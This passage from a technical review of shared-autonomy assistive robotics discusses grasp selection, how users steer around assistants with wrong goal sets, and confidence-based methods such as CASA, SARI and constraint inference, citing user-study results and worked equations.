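The right grasp often depends on the next step. Someone about to drink wants the mug's handle, while someone about to pass the mug to another person may want to leave the handle free. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robot Trajectron V3* that the valid grasps for an object depend on the intended task, but many existing methods assume a single grasp per object. Other methods allow only grasps from above or from the side. The paper also criticises hindsight optimization for relying mostly on straight-line distance and ignoring how the hand is moving and what it might hit. This criticism applies more to the cost function used in the experiments than to the method, which works with any cost function if the designer can calculate the remaining cost.

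Their own system is the successor to the navigation assistant tested with a monkey. It treats every pose that a grasp planner finds as a separate candidate destination, which assumes that the user's preferred grasp is among them. A neural network predicts how the motion will continue, and the system combines this prediction with the user's command. Near an object, it no longer moves on its own when the user pauses, so it doesn't interfere with small corrections.

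Treating each pose as a separate destination suits the handle case better than accepting any grasp. However, Song and colleagues trained the network on 568,277 simulated motions generated by planning software, each ending at a feasible grasp with no task afterward. The network can learn from this data how to reach a grasp, but not which grasp a person would choose before drinking.

A system can even represent the user's next step without using it to choose the grasp. *TASC* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to list what the user might do with the objects in view, such as hit a peg with a hammer. The list helps narrow down which object the user is likely to pick up. Once the assistant has identified the most likely object, it chooses the grasp that needs the least rotation from the hand's current orientation, regardless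 of what the user will do with the object.

TASC only rotates the hand. The user controls where it moves and can still steer it to the hammer's handle, but the wrist may be turning to suit a grasp on the head. In a test with ten novices on a real robot, the success rate for putting a tube into a mug was 0.9 with TASC and 0.6 without assistance. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to TASC's help with inserting the tube, which came after the grasp, so the result doesn't show whether the nearest grasp was a good choice.

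"Nearest" can also mean nearest to what the user indicates. Manschitz, Gueler and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based Grasp and Collision Prediction for Assisted Teleoperation*, gave operators virtual-reality controllers to set a position and orientation for the robot's hand. Close to an object, the assistant looks for a valid grasp as near as possible to the pose the operator set, rather than the best grasp or the one nearest to the robot's hand. An operator who holds the controller as if to take the handle gets a grasp near the handle.

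Six people cleared a table with and without this help. They completed all 12 trials with it and 10 of 12 without it, but took slightly longer on average with it (90.5 seconds against 87.6). Manschitz and colleagues consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. The less experienced operators liked that they only had to show roughly how they wanted to grasp an object. Many users of assistive arms would find even this difficult, because the approach needs an input device that supplies all six numbers at once.

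Another option is to let the user decide when the grasp doesn't matter. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator can delegate the final approach with a hand gesture, and the robot's built-in grasp routine then works out the last alignment of the wrist. The operator can retake control at any time, for example to turn a valve once the robot is holding it.

With a prosthetic hand, the user's own arm does the reaching and software can take over the wrist and fingers, so the way the arm approaches an object gives information about the intended grasp. *Continuous Wrist Control on the Hannes Prosthesis* (2025) describes a system that waits for a signal from the user, predicts which part of the object the user is aiming for and turns the wrist to match. The user then closes the fingers with muscle signals. *Bring Your Own Grasp Generator* (2025), which uses the same prosthesis, generates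 several possible grasps and follows the hand's path to set up the one that fits the user's intention. Both systems treat grasping the handle and grasping the rim as different goals.

Other developers are moving more of the choice to the software. *Using Visual Language Models to Control Bionic Hands* (2025) tests whether a single model can identify an object from an image and work out how to grasp it. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) describes a trend toward controllers that decide what, how and when to grasp, to spare users the effort of confirming every grip. *HannesImitation* (2025) likewise objects that having the user select the object or trigger the hand to close interrupts the natural flow of a grasp. But a mug looks the same in an image whether the user is about to drink from it or hand it to someone, so the less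 the user contributes, the more the software has to rely on the usual grip for that kind of object.

Users can also state the grasp in words. In *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025), a person looks at an object on a screen and says what they want. The system identifies the object and the preferred grasp, then computes a stable grip that meets the spoken request. The assistant doesn't have to infer the grasp from steering, but the user must be able to speak and must know in advance how the robot should hold the object.

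## Steering an assistant that has the wrong goals

A user who can't tell the assistant which way to go around the laptop can still try to steer the arm that way with the joystick. The user models described so far leave this out because they assume that people push the stick as they would if no assistant were running, so that each push points to a goal. Aronson and Short (2024) tested this assumption in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. In one study the assistant had the right goals, and in the other every goal on its list was wrong.

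### A game with the right goals

Twenty-four people, most of them students, used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting across a screen. The ball was hard to control because it could cross the window in under a second. The assistant's goal set contained every bubble. Everyone played three one-minute games: one under direct control, one with the robot's share set to 0.5, and one with it set to 1, where the keys only affected the assistant's belief about which bubble the player wanted.

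People popped more bubbles each time the robot's share rose (p < 10⁻¹² for every pair of games). They spent less time pressing keys under full robot authority than in either of the other games. They also changed direction less as the share rose, with significant differences between every pair of games.

The players' accounts fit these measurements. Under direct control, 16 of the 24 described a specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals. With half assistance, 11 aimed at clusters of bubbles and 10 steered in a general direction, leaving the fine movement to the assistant. Under full robot authority, 10 described pressing keys at random and 8 gave as little input as they could, and one player wrote, "I realized that I was not in control".

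Someone who aims between three bubbles isn't pushing toward any of them, and a key pressed at random gives no information about a goal. The scores didn't suffer, because all bubbles were worth the same ten points and a wrong guess had no penalty. A wrong guess would matter if there were two cups and the user wanted only one of them.

### Cups that were not on the list

For the other study, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passersby to pick up one of two cups filled with candy. The user moved the hand horizontally with a joystick, then pressed a button to start lowering it. The gripper closed at a fixed height. The assistant's three goals were arbitrary points that formed a triangle around the cups, so its help pulled the hand away from both.

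Each of the 30 people in the analysis made four attempts with the robot's share set to 0.5. Their results determined the settings for four more attempts.

| Attempts | People | Robot's share | Speed | Cups grasped | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 30 | 0.5 | Normal | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
| Last four, after 0 or 1 success | 16 | 0.2 | Half | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
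| Last four, after 2 successes | 9 | 0.5 | Normal | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
| Last four, after 3 or 4 successes | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 times normal | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

Everyone got at least one cup. People did slightly better in the second half of each set of four, by 0.3 successes on average over both sets (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56).

Aronson and Short conclude that people adapted, since the assistance would have pulled anyone who steered as if it weren't there off course. Some of the successes have a simpler explanation. A person can watch the hand and push back whenever it drifts without knowing how the assistant works, and when the assistant's share of control is 0.5, a full push is as strong as the assistant's pull. At 0.8 a full push is only a quarter as strong, so pushing back is unlikely to explain why five people still succeeded half the time.

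The study had no trials under direct control, so it can't show how much the wrong goals hindered people. The jump to 95% is suggestive, but those 16 people also had a slower arm and four attempts' practice. Aronson and Short's samples of 24 and 30 participants are large for the field. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, surveyed 195 papers and found that 41 had fewer than two participants and that the larger studies had a median of 10. But nearly everyone in both of Aronson and Short's samples was a student, and the tasks were simple.

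Several people said they first looked for a position above the cup where the hand would stay put, and then started the descent. Nobody had designed these resting points into the assistant.

### The belief as something to steer

In their control-theoretic analysis, Aronson and Short explain where the resting points come from. They treat the assistant as part of the machine the user operates, with the belief as its internal state. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a running total:

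$$\ell_t(g) = \ell_{t-1}(g) + \log P(u_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Here $\ell_t(g)$ is the logarithm of the belief in goal $g$, apart from a constant that is the same for all goals. This running total is the integrator from the worked example.

In the detour example, while the hand is still near its start, each push straight at cup B adds 1 to B's lead over A on this scale, and each push straight at A subtracts 1. Five pushes at B bring the belief in B to 0.993, and ten bring it to 0.99995. A user who then decides on A needs five pushes at A in the first case and ten in the second just to make the two cups equally likely again. The user can't see this lag growing, because the arm behaves almost identically in both cases. Besides the leak described earlier, Aronson and Short suggest a term that responds to changes in the input, which would give a sudden turn more weight. They haven't tested either remedy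 with users.

The analysis also shows where the hand goes when the robot has full authority. In open space, it heads for the average of the goal locations, weighted by belief:

$$\bar{x}_t = \sum_{g} b_t(g)\, x_g$$

where $x_g$ is the location of goal $g$. The user's inputs move this invisible point, the hand follows it, and if the hand gets there it stops. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest that it may be why users are often dissatisfied with assistants that make them faster.

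The robot's three goals formed a triangle, and the cups stood inside it. The average of the goals, weighted by the robot's belief, can lie anywhere in the triangle, so people could hold the hand above a cup by balancing the belief among three goals they didn't want. Cups outside the triangle would have been a harder test, because no belief makes the robot's pull zero there, and nobody could have reached them if the robot had full authority.

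### Left or right of the laptop

As the worked example noted, a user whose input only updates the robot's belief can pass the laptop on the right but never on the left. The reason is the weighted average, as can be derived from the model, though this is not an experimental result. The hand starts at (0, 0), cup A is at (0, 10), cup B is at (6, 8) and the laptop is at (0, 5). The robot has full authority and moves the hand one unit after each input.

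The weighted average of the two cups' positions always lies on the line between them. The hand only moves toward points on that line, so it can't leave the triangle formed by its starting point and the two cups. The point (3, 5), to the right of the laptop, is inside this triangle, but (−3, 5), the same distance to the left, is outside.

To take the hand straight through (3, 5), the user has to keep the belief in B at 0.83, which puts the average at (5, 8.3). They therefore have to act as if they want cup B, which they don't, though they needn't do this deliberately. If the user pushes toward (3, 5) six times, the assistant takes the pushes as evidence that they want B and brings the hand to about (3.4, 4.9), close to where the user wanted it. But after the user's first push toward A, the belief in B is still 0.91 and the hand keeps moving right. It turns toward A on the second push.

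A user who pushes toward (−3, 5) also pushes away from B, so the belief in A passes 0.99 after two inputs. The average is then almost exactly at cup A, and the hand travels straight ahead, over the middle of the laptop. Pushing further to the left only makes the assistant more certain of A. If a lamp stands on the right, the user has no safe route. A third object at (−6, 8) would help even if nobody wanted it, because the hand could then be drawn to the left.

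When the user keeps some direct control, they can steer the hand out of the triangle, provided that some input still moves it that way. Some assistants translate a simple joystick's inputs into coordinated arm movements that they have learned from data. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) points out that if every input moves the arm toward the likeliest goal, the user can't correct a mistake or change their mind. The paper therefore adds a training term that rewards the system for keeping some input that leads toward each goal. In simulations, *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) found that this lets users switch goals partway through. The term covers only goals on the list, so it wouldn't guarantee that the user could steer around the left of the laptop.

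### Inputs that no longer point at the goal

When users steer around the assistant, their inputs also stop matching the direction they want to go. Suppose the assistant gives cup A a probability of 0.9, steers straight ahead and has a 0.5 share of control. The user wants to pass on the right, along a course 31 degrees from straight ahead. The hand moves halfway between the two commanded directions, so the user has to push at 62 degrees to move at 31.

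If the user had pushed at 31 degrees, the assistant's belief in A would have fallen to 0.82. The push at 62 degrees lowers it to about 0.5, because that input is roughly nine times as likely from someone who wants B than from someone who wants A. The user's correction for the assistant's pull has therefore made its inference worse. An assistant that learns from past interactions, like Jonnavittula and Losey's, could also mistake the exaggerated push for the motion the user wanted.

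Exploration causes a similar problem. One participant in the cup study began by moving the arm around to see how it responded. Those movements had no goal, but the usual user model treats each one as evidence for some goal.

One answer is to change the robot's model of the user. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) displayed the robot's belief about the user's goal as percentages. They found that people gave less input when they saw this display, in an online study with 25 people and on a real arm with 10. They then rewrote the user's cost function so that it penalized effort more under a goal the display already shows as likely. With this change, a continued push is stronger evidence against the displayed goal, and the robot's share of control increases when the user lets go. In a further test with 12 people, this version required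 less input in all three kitchen tasks.

Letting go can mean agreement, but in the bubble game people also gave minimal input when they thought it made no difference. Under this rule, a user who has given up on passing to the left of the laptop would hand the robot more control. The display wouldn't help either, because it would correctly show 99% for cup A.

Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, go further and model how much the user reasons about the robot. The simplest simulated user ignores the robot. The next responds as well as possible to a robot designed for the simplest user, and so on. The robot compares the observed motion with the motion each simulated user would have produced, and keeps a probability for each user. The method doesn't assume that people steer as if they were alone, but it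 can't identify behaviour outside its set of simulated users, who all pursue the same known task. So far it has run only in simulation.

### What coping costs the user

Aronson and Short conclude from their studies that if people can work around an assistant, its model of the task needn't be complete, and it can leave part of the job to the user's expertise. The cup study gives this some support, especially when the robot's share was 0.2.

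But a share that low gives little help when the goals are right. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people grasp objects with an assistant whose list of possible goals included the right ones. People needed 89 control actions per grasp without assistance and 85 when the robot's share was 0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They needed 65 at 0.5 and 44 at 0.99. Larger shares save more work but leave the user less able to override a mistake.

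Brooks and Szafir also tested whether people cooperate more readily when they can see what the assistant is about to do. Without a display, users let the robot move on its own for 33% of the motion. A marker on the inferred goal raised this to 39%, not a significant change. When the headset also showed the path the hand would take, it was 58%. Users evidently wanted to know the arm's route as well as its destination. In the detour, showing the path would at least warn the user that the arm was about to cross the laptop.

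Working around an assistant takes effort even when the workaround succeeds. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people operating two robot arms at first reported more mental and physical workload with assistance than without it, and the paper attributes some of the difficulty to negotiating control with an active assistant. In a case study in *SAPS* (2026), an expert user with quadriplegia performed as well or better with assistance but preferred direct control and found it less work on the real robot. This is one person's experience, but such systems are meant for people with this kind of disability. Users limited to a headrest switch or a sip-and-puff device would find it even harder to keep an assistant's belief balanced between two cups.

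Losing control is also a drawback for users, even when the assistant has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 24 people reached for a can using a robot that took different shares of the control. As the robot's share rose, their paths tended to get shorter, but they felt less like they were causing the movement. When they could set the share with a dial, they left the dial untouched in two thirds of the trials, perhaps because adjusting it was one more thing to attend to.

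The same study proposes measuring the angle between the user's command and the robot's motion, which could reveal the conflict over the laptop. When the user tries to pass on the left under full robot authority, this angle grows from 34 degrees at the start to about 90 beside the laptop, while the belief in cup A stays above 0.99 from the second input on. A large angle can also mean that the assistant is correcting a clumsy input, so the angle can't show who is right, but it can detect disagreement about the route, which a belief over two cups cannot.

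## Pouring when the assistant knows only places

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) proposed Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), an early method in which a robot measures how badly its known goals fit the user's input. The robot helps as long as one of them fits. If none does, it gives the user full control and can ask for demonstrations of the missing task. The hardest test was pouring from a cup when the robot knew only places to go.

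### Places and pouring as costs

CASA describes every goal by a cost function over the whole motion. For a place $g$, this can be the distance to $g$, added up over all the states $x$ that the arm passes through:

$$C_g(\xi) = \sum_{x \in \xi} \lVert x - g \rVert$$

A distance can't describe pouring, because the cup has to stay upright until it reaches the right spot and then tilt. The cost function for pouring is therefore a neural network, trained on demonstrations, that takes a motion and returns a number. Since both goals have cost functions, the assistant can compare "go to this place" with "pour the cup" in a single calculation.

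### Estimating how well a goal fits

In the noisily rational user model, the designer normally fixes $\beta$, the user's assumed reliability. Zurek and colleagues instead estimate it from the user's motion, separately for each goal. They adapted this idea from work on people physically correcting a robot. A low $\beta$ for a goal means that goal explains the motion poorly.

The estimate depends on the excess cost, which is how much worse the user's motion is than the best motion for that goal:

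$$E_g = C_g(\xi_{0\to t}) + C_g(\xi^*_{t\to T}) - C_g(\xi^*_{0\to T})$$

These are the three terms from Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for the probability of a goal, where $T$ is the end time. A user who has made no mistakes has an excess of zero.

After $t$ inputs of $k$ dimensions each, the probability of the user's motion depends on $\beta$ approximately as

$$P(\xi_{0\to t} \mid g, \beta) \propto \beta^{tk/2}\, e^{-\beta E_g}$$

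Raising $\beta$ has two opposite effects. It makes costly motions less likely, which shrinks the exponential, but it also concentrates the probability on good motions, which is where the factor $\beta^{tk/2}$ comes from. The best estimate is the value at which the two effects balance. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives $tk/(2\beta) - E_g = 0$, so

$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{tk}{2E_g}$$

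The number of inputs is in the numerator because even a competent user accumulates small errors over time, so the average excess per input matters rather than the total.

The user's share of control is $1/\hat\beta_g$ for the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 1, and the robot gets the rest. For example, if a user has made 20 inputs on an arm with seven joints, $tk = 140$. At an excess cost of 10, $\hat\beta$ is 7 and the robot's share is about 0.86. The robot's share falls linearly as the excess cost grows, reaching 0.5 at 35 and 0 at 70. It stays at 0 for higher excess costs, such as 100, where $\hat\beta$ is 0.7.

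Zurek and colleagues also add a constant $\lambda$ to the excess cost, which keeps $\hat\beta$ finite when the user starts perfectly. This constant delays help, so with $\lambda = 10$ on the same arm, even a perfect user gets none until the third input.

### Confidence and belief

Suppose that after those 20 inputs the excess cost is 100 for a mug and 110 for a bowl. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the mug is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the bowl, so an assistant that blends according to its belief takes control. The confidence estimates are 0.70 for the mug and 0.64 for the bowl, so CASA leaves the user in control. It uses the belief only to choose which goal to help with, not how much help to give.

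Zurek and colleagues ran this comparison on a path straight to a place missing from the robot's list. In the belief-based version, the robot's share of control rose from 0, when the known goals were equally likely, to 1, when one was certain. Belief in one of the wrong goals quickly approached 1, which would have left the user with no control. Confidence in both known goals, however, stayed so low that the user would have kept full control. The comparison used only one path, but the belief failed for the same general reason as in the detour example.

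### The study

Eleven people, most with a technical background, used a keyboard to control a simulated arm with seven joints. Six keys moved the hand and two rotated it. The first task was to move to a place on the robot's list, the second was to move to a place not on the list, and the third was to pour at a place not on the list. Before each task, participants watched an example of the motion they were supposed to make. They did the tasks without assistance, with ordinary blending and with CASA.

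The ordinary blending assistant increased its share of control as the hand got closer to the most likely known goal. Zurek and colleagues chose this rule because they considered distance more robust than belief. But in both unknown tasks, the correct path passed near a known place, where the assistant took control and pulled the user toward the wrong goal. If the path had stayed far from every known place, the assistant would also have left the user in control, so the layout of the tasks favoured CASA.

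When the goal was on the list, CASA did about as well as blending, and people put in less effort and made fewer errors than without assistance. On the two unknown tasks together, people pressed fewer keys with CASA than with blending (p = .0005) and stayed closer to the example motion (p = .005). The robot hadn't yet learned the new tasks, so the gain came from not interfering, and the results were close to those without assistance.

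It is less certain how close CASA's error was to the error with no assistance. For pouring, the statistical test ruled out only that CASA's error was more than 4.5 points worse. The workshop version of *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* plots the average errors on a scale that ends at 15, so 4.5 is a generous margin. Before CASA had learned the unknown tasks, it no longer got in participants' way but didn't help them either, and they gave it low ratings for understanding and usefulness.

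### Why the wrong help looked smooth

The study also measured the sum of squared velocities, which is lower for smoother and more economical motions. Ordinary blending scored best on the pouring task, although Zurek and colleagues report that it forced users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

The motion was smooth because the robot had most of the control, so the users' uneven key presses had little effect. Stopping at the wrong place also takes less movement than going on to the right one and tilting the cup, which probably helped. Smoothness doesn't measure whether anything came out of the cup, so a study that reported only smoothness would have ranked the assistant that prevented the pour above the one that allowed it.

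Smooth help can mislead users as well. *Legible Shared Autonomy* points out that users can't quickly spot a wrong inference until the robot's motion clearly departs from what they want. If the wrong goal lies in roughly the same direction as the right one, the robot may already have a large share of control by then. An automatic check is useful because it doesn't depend on the user noticing the error in time.

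### Careful, shaky or new

The example with two cups and a laptop shows what the check can detect about manner. Cup A is again at (0, 10) and cup B at (6, 8). The cost of each goal is the distance to the cup, added up over the inputs, and the hand can move at most one unit per input in two dimensions. The assistant only watches. These are its estimates for four constructed users after four inputs:

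| What the user does | $\hat\beta$ for A | $\hat\beta$ for B | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for A around the laptop | 0.55 | 13.8 | 0.93, toward B |
| Heads straight for A at half speed | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Heads for A with a shaky hand, swerving 45 degrees right and left | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Heads for an unlisted cup at (−6, 8) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0 |

The detour passes the check, as the first example suggested. It fits cup B so well that the assistant would take almost full control and steer toward the wrong cup. When the user turns toward A after six inputs, the robot's share of control drops from 0.91 to 0.40 after one input and to zero after two. CASA would give up control quickly, but it would not become confident enough in A to help before the hand arrived.

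The slow user wants a cup on the list and takes the straightest path to it, but CASA treats the motion as a new task. The cost function adds the remaining distance at every step, so any delay counts as an error. A cost based only on direction, like the cosine in the first example, would ignore speed even when speed is part of the task.

The estimate for A is the same whether the user is shaky or wants a different cup. Zurek and colleagues concede that a user whose motion is very noisy might seem to be attempting a new goal when the goal is a known one. This is a serious limitation for assistive robots, because tremor or a crude input device can make someone's motion noisy. Such a user would lose help with familiar tasks, and the robot might ask for demonstrations of tasks it has already learned.

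A more lenient check doesn't solve this. The cutoff at $\hat\beta = 1$ depends on the scale of the costs, so measuring the distances in units ten times as long makes every estimate ten times as high. The robot's share is then 0.55 for the slow user, who gets help toward cup A, and about 0.75 for the shaky user. But it is also about 0.75 for the user who wants the unlisted cup, who gets help toward the wrong one.

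### Learning the missing task

When its confidence in every known goal falls below a threshold, the robot can ask the user to demonstrate the task without assistance. It then learns a cost for the new task by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that would explain the user's behaviour. The robot adjusts the neural network that computes the cost, lowering the cost of the demonstrated motions and raising the cost of the motions that currently have the lowest costs. It repeats this until the lowest-cost motions resemble the demonstrations, then adds the new cost to its list.

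Participants gave five demonstrations of each unknown task. For the unknown place, the learned assistance reduced effort but not error compared with no assistance. The benefit was clearer for pouring, where people made less effort (p < .0001) and the motion was smoother (p = .0054). On the unknown tasks, participants rated only the learned assistance well.

A cost function learned this way can include manner, since a demonstration shows how the user moves as well as where. Someone could teach "to the mug, slowly" as a new task. But each combination of destination and manner would need its own entry on the list, and the earlier example of five destinations and four yes-or-no manners had 80 combinations. At five demonstrations each, the user would have to give 400.

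The demonstrations can also fit more than one wish. *GIFT* (2026) warns that when demonstrations cover only some situations, the robot can learn an objective that explains them but misses what the person intended. If the laptop is in the same place in all five demonstrations, they fit both "stay away from the laptop" and "go through this point", and the difference appears only when someone moves the laptop.

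### A test on a real arm

In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) compared CASA with their own method on a real robot arm. Ten people without disabilities used the arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup into the pan and stir the soup. In one part of the experiment, people poured while the robot knew only how to drop. CASA should have given them full control, but its own share of control stayed close to the cap of 0.6 the experimenters had set. People took significantly longer than without assistance, and the same happened when they stirred and the robot knew only how to drop and pour.

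Dropping and pouring both involve carrying an object to the middle of the pan, and they differ mainly in what happens there. This similarity may explain why CASA mistook one for the other. If so, its check failed to detect a difference in manner. But Jonnavittula and colleagues built this version of CASA and had a competing method to promote, so the mistake may be partly due to their implementation.

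SARI, a method by Jonnavittula and colleagues, imitates the user's earlier motions without inferring a cost function. A separate classifier learns to distinguish recorded inputs from artificially distorted copies, and the robot's share of control depends on how familiar the current input looks. If a user always takes a wide route around obstacles, the robot learns to take it too. The researchers found that SARI gave people much more control than CASA during the unfamiliar tasks, and nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

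SARI also has trouble with small differences. A mathematical analysis by Jonnavittula and colleagues shows that the worst errors occur when a new goal is close but not identical to an old one, because the inputs then look familiar. A slightly more careful version of a known motion would be such a goal. In another experiment, SARI's assistance got worse as the number of skills grew to eight, partly because different skills took the arm through similar positions.

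A check can also be too strict. Jonnavittula and colleagues tried an alternative that compared repeated predictions from the robot's own policy and withdrew help when they disagreed. With this check, the robot rarely helped a simulated user lift a glass, even though it had seen the task five times. The check treated ordinary variation between attempts as a sign that the robot didn't know the task.

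### Finding out what is missing

Resistance from an assistant with the wrong goal is still a problem. In Fu and colleagues' 2026 study, participants said one comparison assistant "often resisted their inputs". Recent work differs on what a robot should do when a user moves unexpectedly.

*Adaptor* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) treats most differences between users as noise that the robot should ignore. It adds random disturbances to expert demonstrations so that the robot learns to recognize the same intention in a less skilled user's motion. It also reduces each path to a few key points, chosen so that straight lines between them stay within a set distance of the original. This suits the shaky user in the table but removes some information about manner. Two people who follow the same path at different speeds can produce the same key points, because the selection depends only on the path's shape.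 A small detour also disappears if it stays within the set distance.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to identify which part of the user's wish the robot has missed. Bobu also worked on CASA. The robot learns a weighted cost from demonstrations of carrying a coffee cup, with features such as the cup's tilt and the hand's distance from a laptop. Each feature has its own $\beta$, which represents how consistently the person attended to that feature, instead of a single $\beta$ for the whole motion.

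The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop changes each time, the person probably paid attention to the tilt and not to the laptop. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy keeping the cup level. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it reports that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks the person to pay attention to that distance in further demonstrations.

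Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned cost by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of performance. The new demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had only watched the robot carry out what it had learned. The improvement was small, but naming the feature led to significantly better results than either of the other conditions (p < .001 for both).

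The experimenters had told participants which four features mattered, and the robot always named the correct one, so the study tested whether the question helps but not whether the robot can find the right question. The method did find missing features in simulation, but it requires a list of candidate features and several complete demonstrations to compare, whereas a user steering around the laptop for the first time has given the robot only part of one motion.

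## Carrying a full glass: inferring a constraint from the user's input

Merker and colleagues' robot weighed the tilt of a coffee cup against other features. Mehr, Horowitz and Dragan (2016), in *Inferring and assisting with constraints in shared autonomy*, treat tilt as a constraint instead. Their example is a robot hand carrying a glass, which can tilt only so far before it spills. They argue that keeping within such limits is the hardest part of a task for the operator. The input interface responds late, carries little information and is too coarse for small corrections, so the operator may be unable to keep within some limits. Holding a glass level is easy for the robot. Their assistant therefore infers constraints from the operator's input and helps maintain them to a degree that depends on its confidence. They evaluated it in a user study.

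The user decides where the glass goes and the robot keeps it level, so it shouldn't spill even if the user takes it somewhere the designer never listed as a destination, such as a windowsill. But the robot has to infer which constraint applies, and its evidence is the input of a user who has trouble keeping to that constraint.

### Motions as evidence for a constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019) give a general method for inferring constraints in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use it on recordings of complete motions, but the same reasoning applies to joystick input.

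The robot first predicts how the person would move without the constraint. For this, Scobee and Sastry apply the noisily rational user model to whole motions. Adding a constraint $h$ removes the motions that break it and shares out their probability among the rest. For any motion $\xi$ that obeys $h$,

$$P(\xi \mid h) = \frac{e^{-C_g(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ obeys } h} e^{-C_g(\xi')}}$$

and for any other motion the probability is zero. If $h$ rules out a share $q$ of the predicted motion, the sum shrinks to $1-q$ of its former size, and every motion that remains becomes $1/(1-q)$ times as likely. For $N$ observed motions, none of which breaks the constraint, this gives

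$$\frac{P(\text{motions} \mid h)}{P(\text{motions} \mid \text{no constraint})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^N$$

Suppose the robot predicts that, without a constraint, 30% of a user's motions across the table would tilt the glass past 15 degrees. If the user makes ten motions and none tilts the glass that far, this result is $(1/0.7)^{10}$, or about 35, times as likely with the constraint as without it. With two motions, it is about twice as likely. If the robot gave the constraint a probability of 0.5 beforehand, it would raise that to 0.97 after ten motions or 0.67 after two.

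A person carrying their first glass needs help before they have finished even one motion. Checking the tilt a hundred times doesn't give the robot a hundred pieces of evidence, for the same reason that the four pushes in the detour were one decision. Early help therefore depends mostly on the starting probability, which a designer could raise when the camera shows a full glass. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* moves most of the calculation to a preparation stage, which lets a robot infer constraints as soon as it observes a motion but doesn't give it more evidence. One of the paper's tests used a person driving a model car.

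Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that rules out the most predicted motion without ruling out any observed motion. If they considered every possible constraint, they would always select the one that forbids everything the person hasn't done. They therefore consider only small constraints, each forbidding a single state, action or feature, and add them one at a time. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted motions by no more than a threshold, which they set to 0.1.

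That reduction equals $-\ln(1-q)$, so a constraint passes if no motion breaks it and it rules out more than about 9.5% of the motion still predicted. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of motions, so the tilt limit passes after two motions as easily as after ten. More motions help because they are more likely to include one that breaks a false candidate. A user with no tilt limit would keep the glass within 15 degrees throughout two motions 49% of the time, but throughout ten motions only 3% of the time. If a designer lists 20 false candidates that each rule out 30% of the predicted motion, about ten will survive two motions on average, and fewer than one will survive ten motions.

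Simulations by Scobee and Sastry showed the same pattern. On a grid of 81 squares, false constraints became rarer with more motions and with a higher threshold. With fewer than ten motions and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could match the data closely even when many were false.

The paper also tested its method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. With the floor divided into one-foot squares, the method learned the walkers' usual preferences from recordings without the obstacle, then looked for forbidden squares. It found the obstacle, though not every square of it, and wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but could also have marked more squares wrongly.

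### Users who sometimes slip

Under this rule, a single motion that breaks a constraint reduces that constraint's probability to zero. This poorly suits the users Mehr and colleagues have in mind, who need help because they can't keep the glass level. If one slip reaches 22 degrees, the method rules out the 15-degree limit. It could still infer a looser limit, such as 25 degrees, but the glass would start to spill before reaching that angle. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and suggest softening the requirement in later work.

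Suppose that even a user who wants the glass level tilts it too far in 10% of motions, compared with 30% for a user who doesn't care. Each level motion then multiplies the odds of the constraint by $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$, and each slip multiplies them by $0.1/0.3$, or one third. Ten level motions multiply the odds by 12, instead of the 35 we get if a user who wants the glass level never slips. With one slip among the ten, the factor is 3.2, and with two it is 0.83, which counts slightly against the constraint. A user with a strong tremor might slip in 30% of motions while trying to keep the glass level, and then the motions would provide no evidence either way. The people who most need the robot to keep the glass level therefore give it the weakest evidence that they want this.

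A margin of safety can also hide the limit. Someone who never tilts the glass past 5 degrees may have a limit of 5, or a limit of 15 and an unsteady hand. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to systems in which the same action can have different results. It estimates the constraint and how much risk the person accepts together.

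### False and missed constraints

If the robot infers a constraint that the user doesn't have, it blocks something the user wants, for example by holding the glass level while the user is trying to pour. The robot may also miss a real constraint and let the glass spill.

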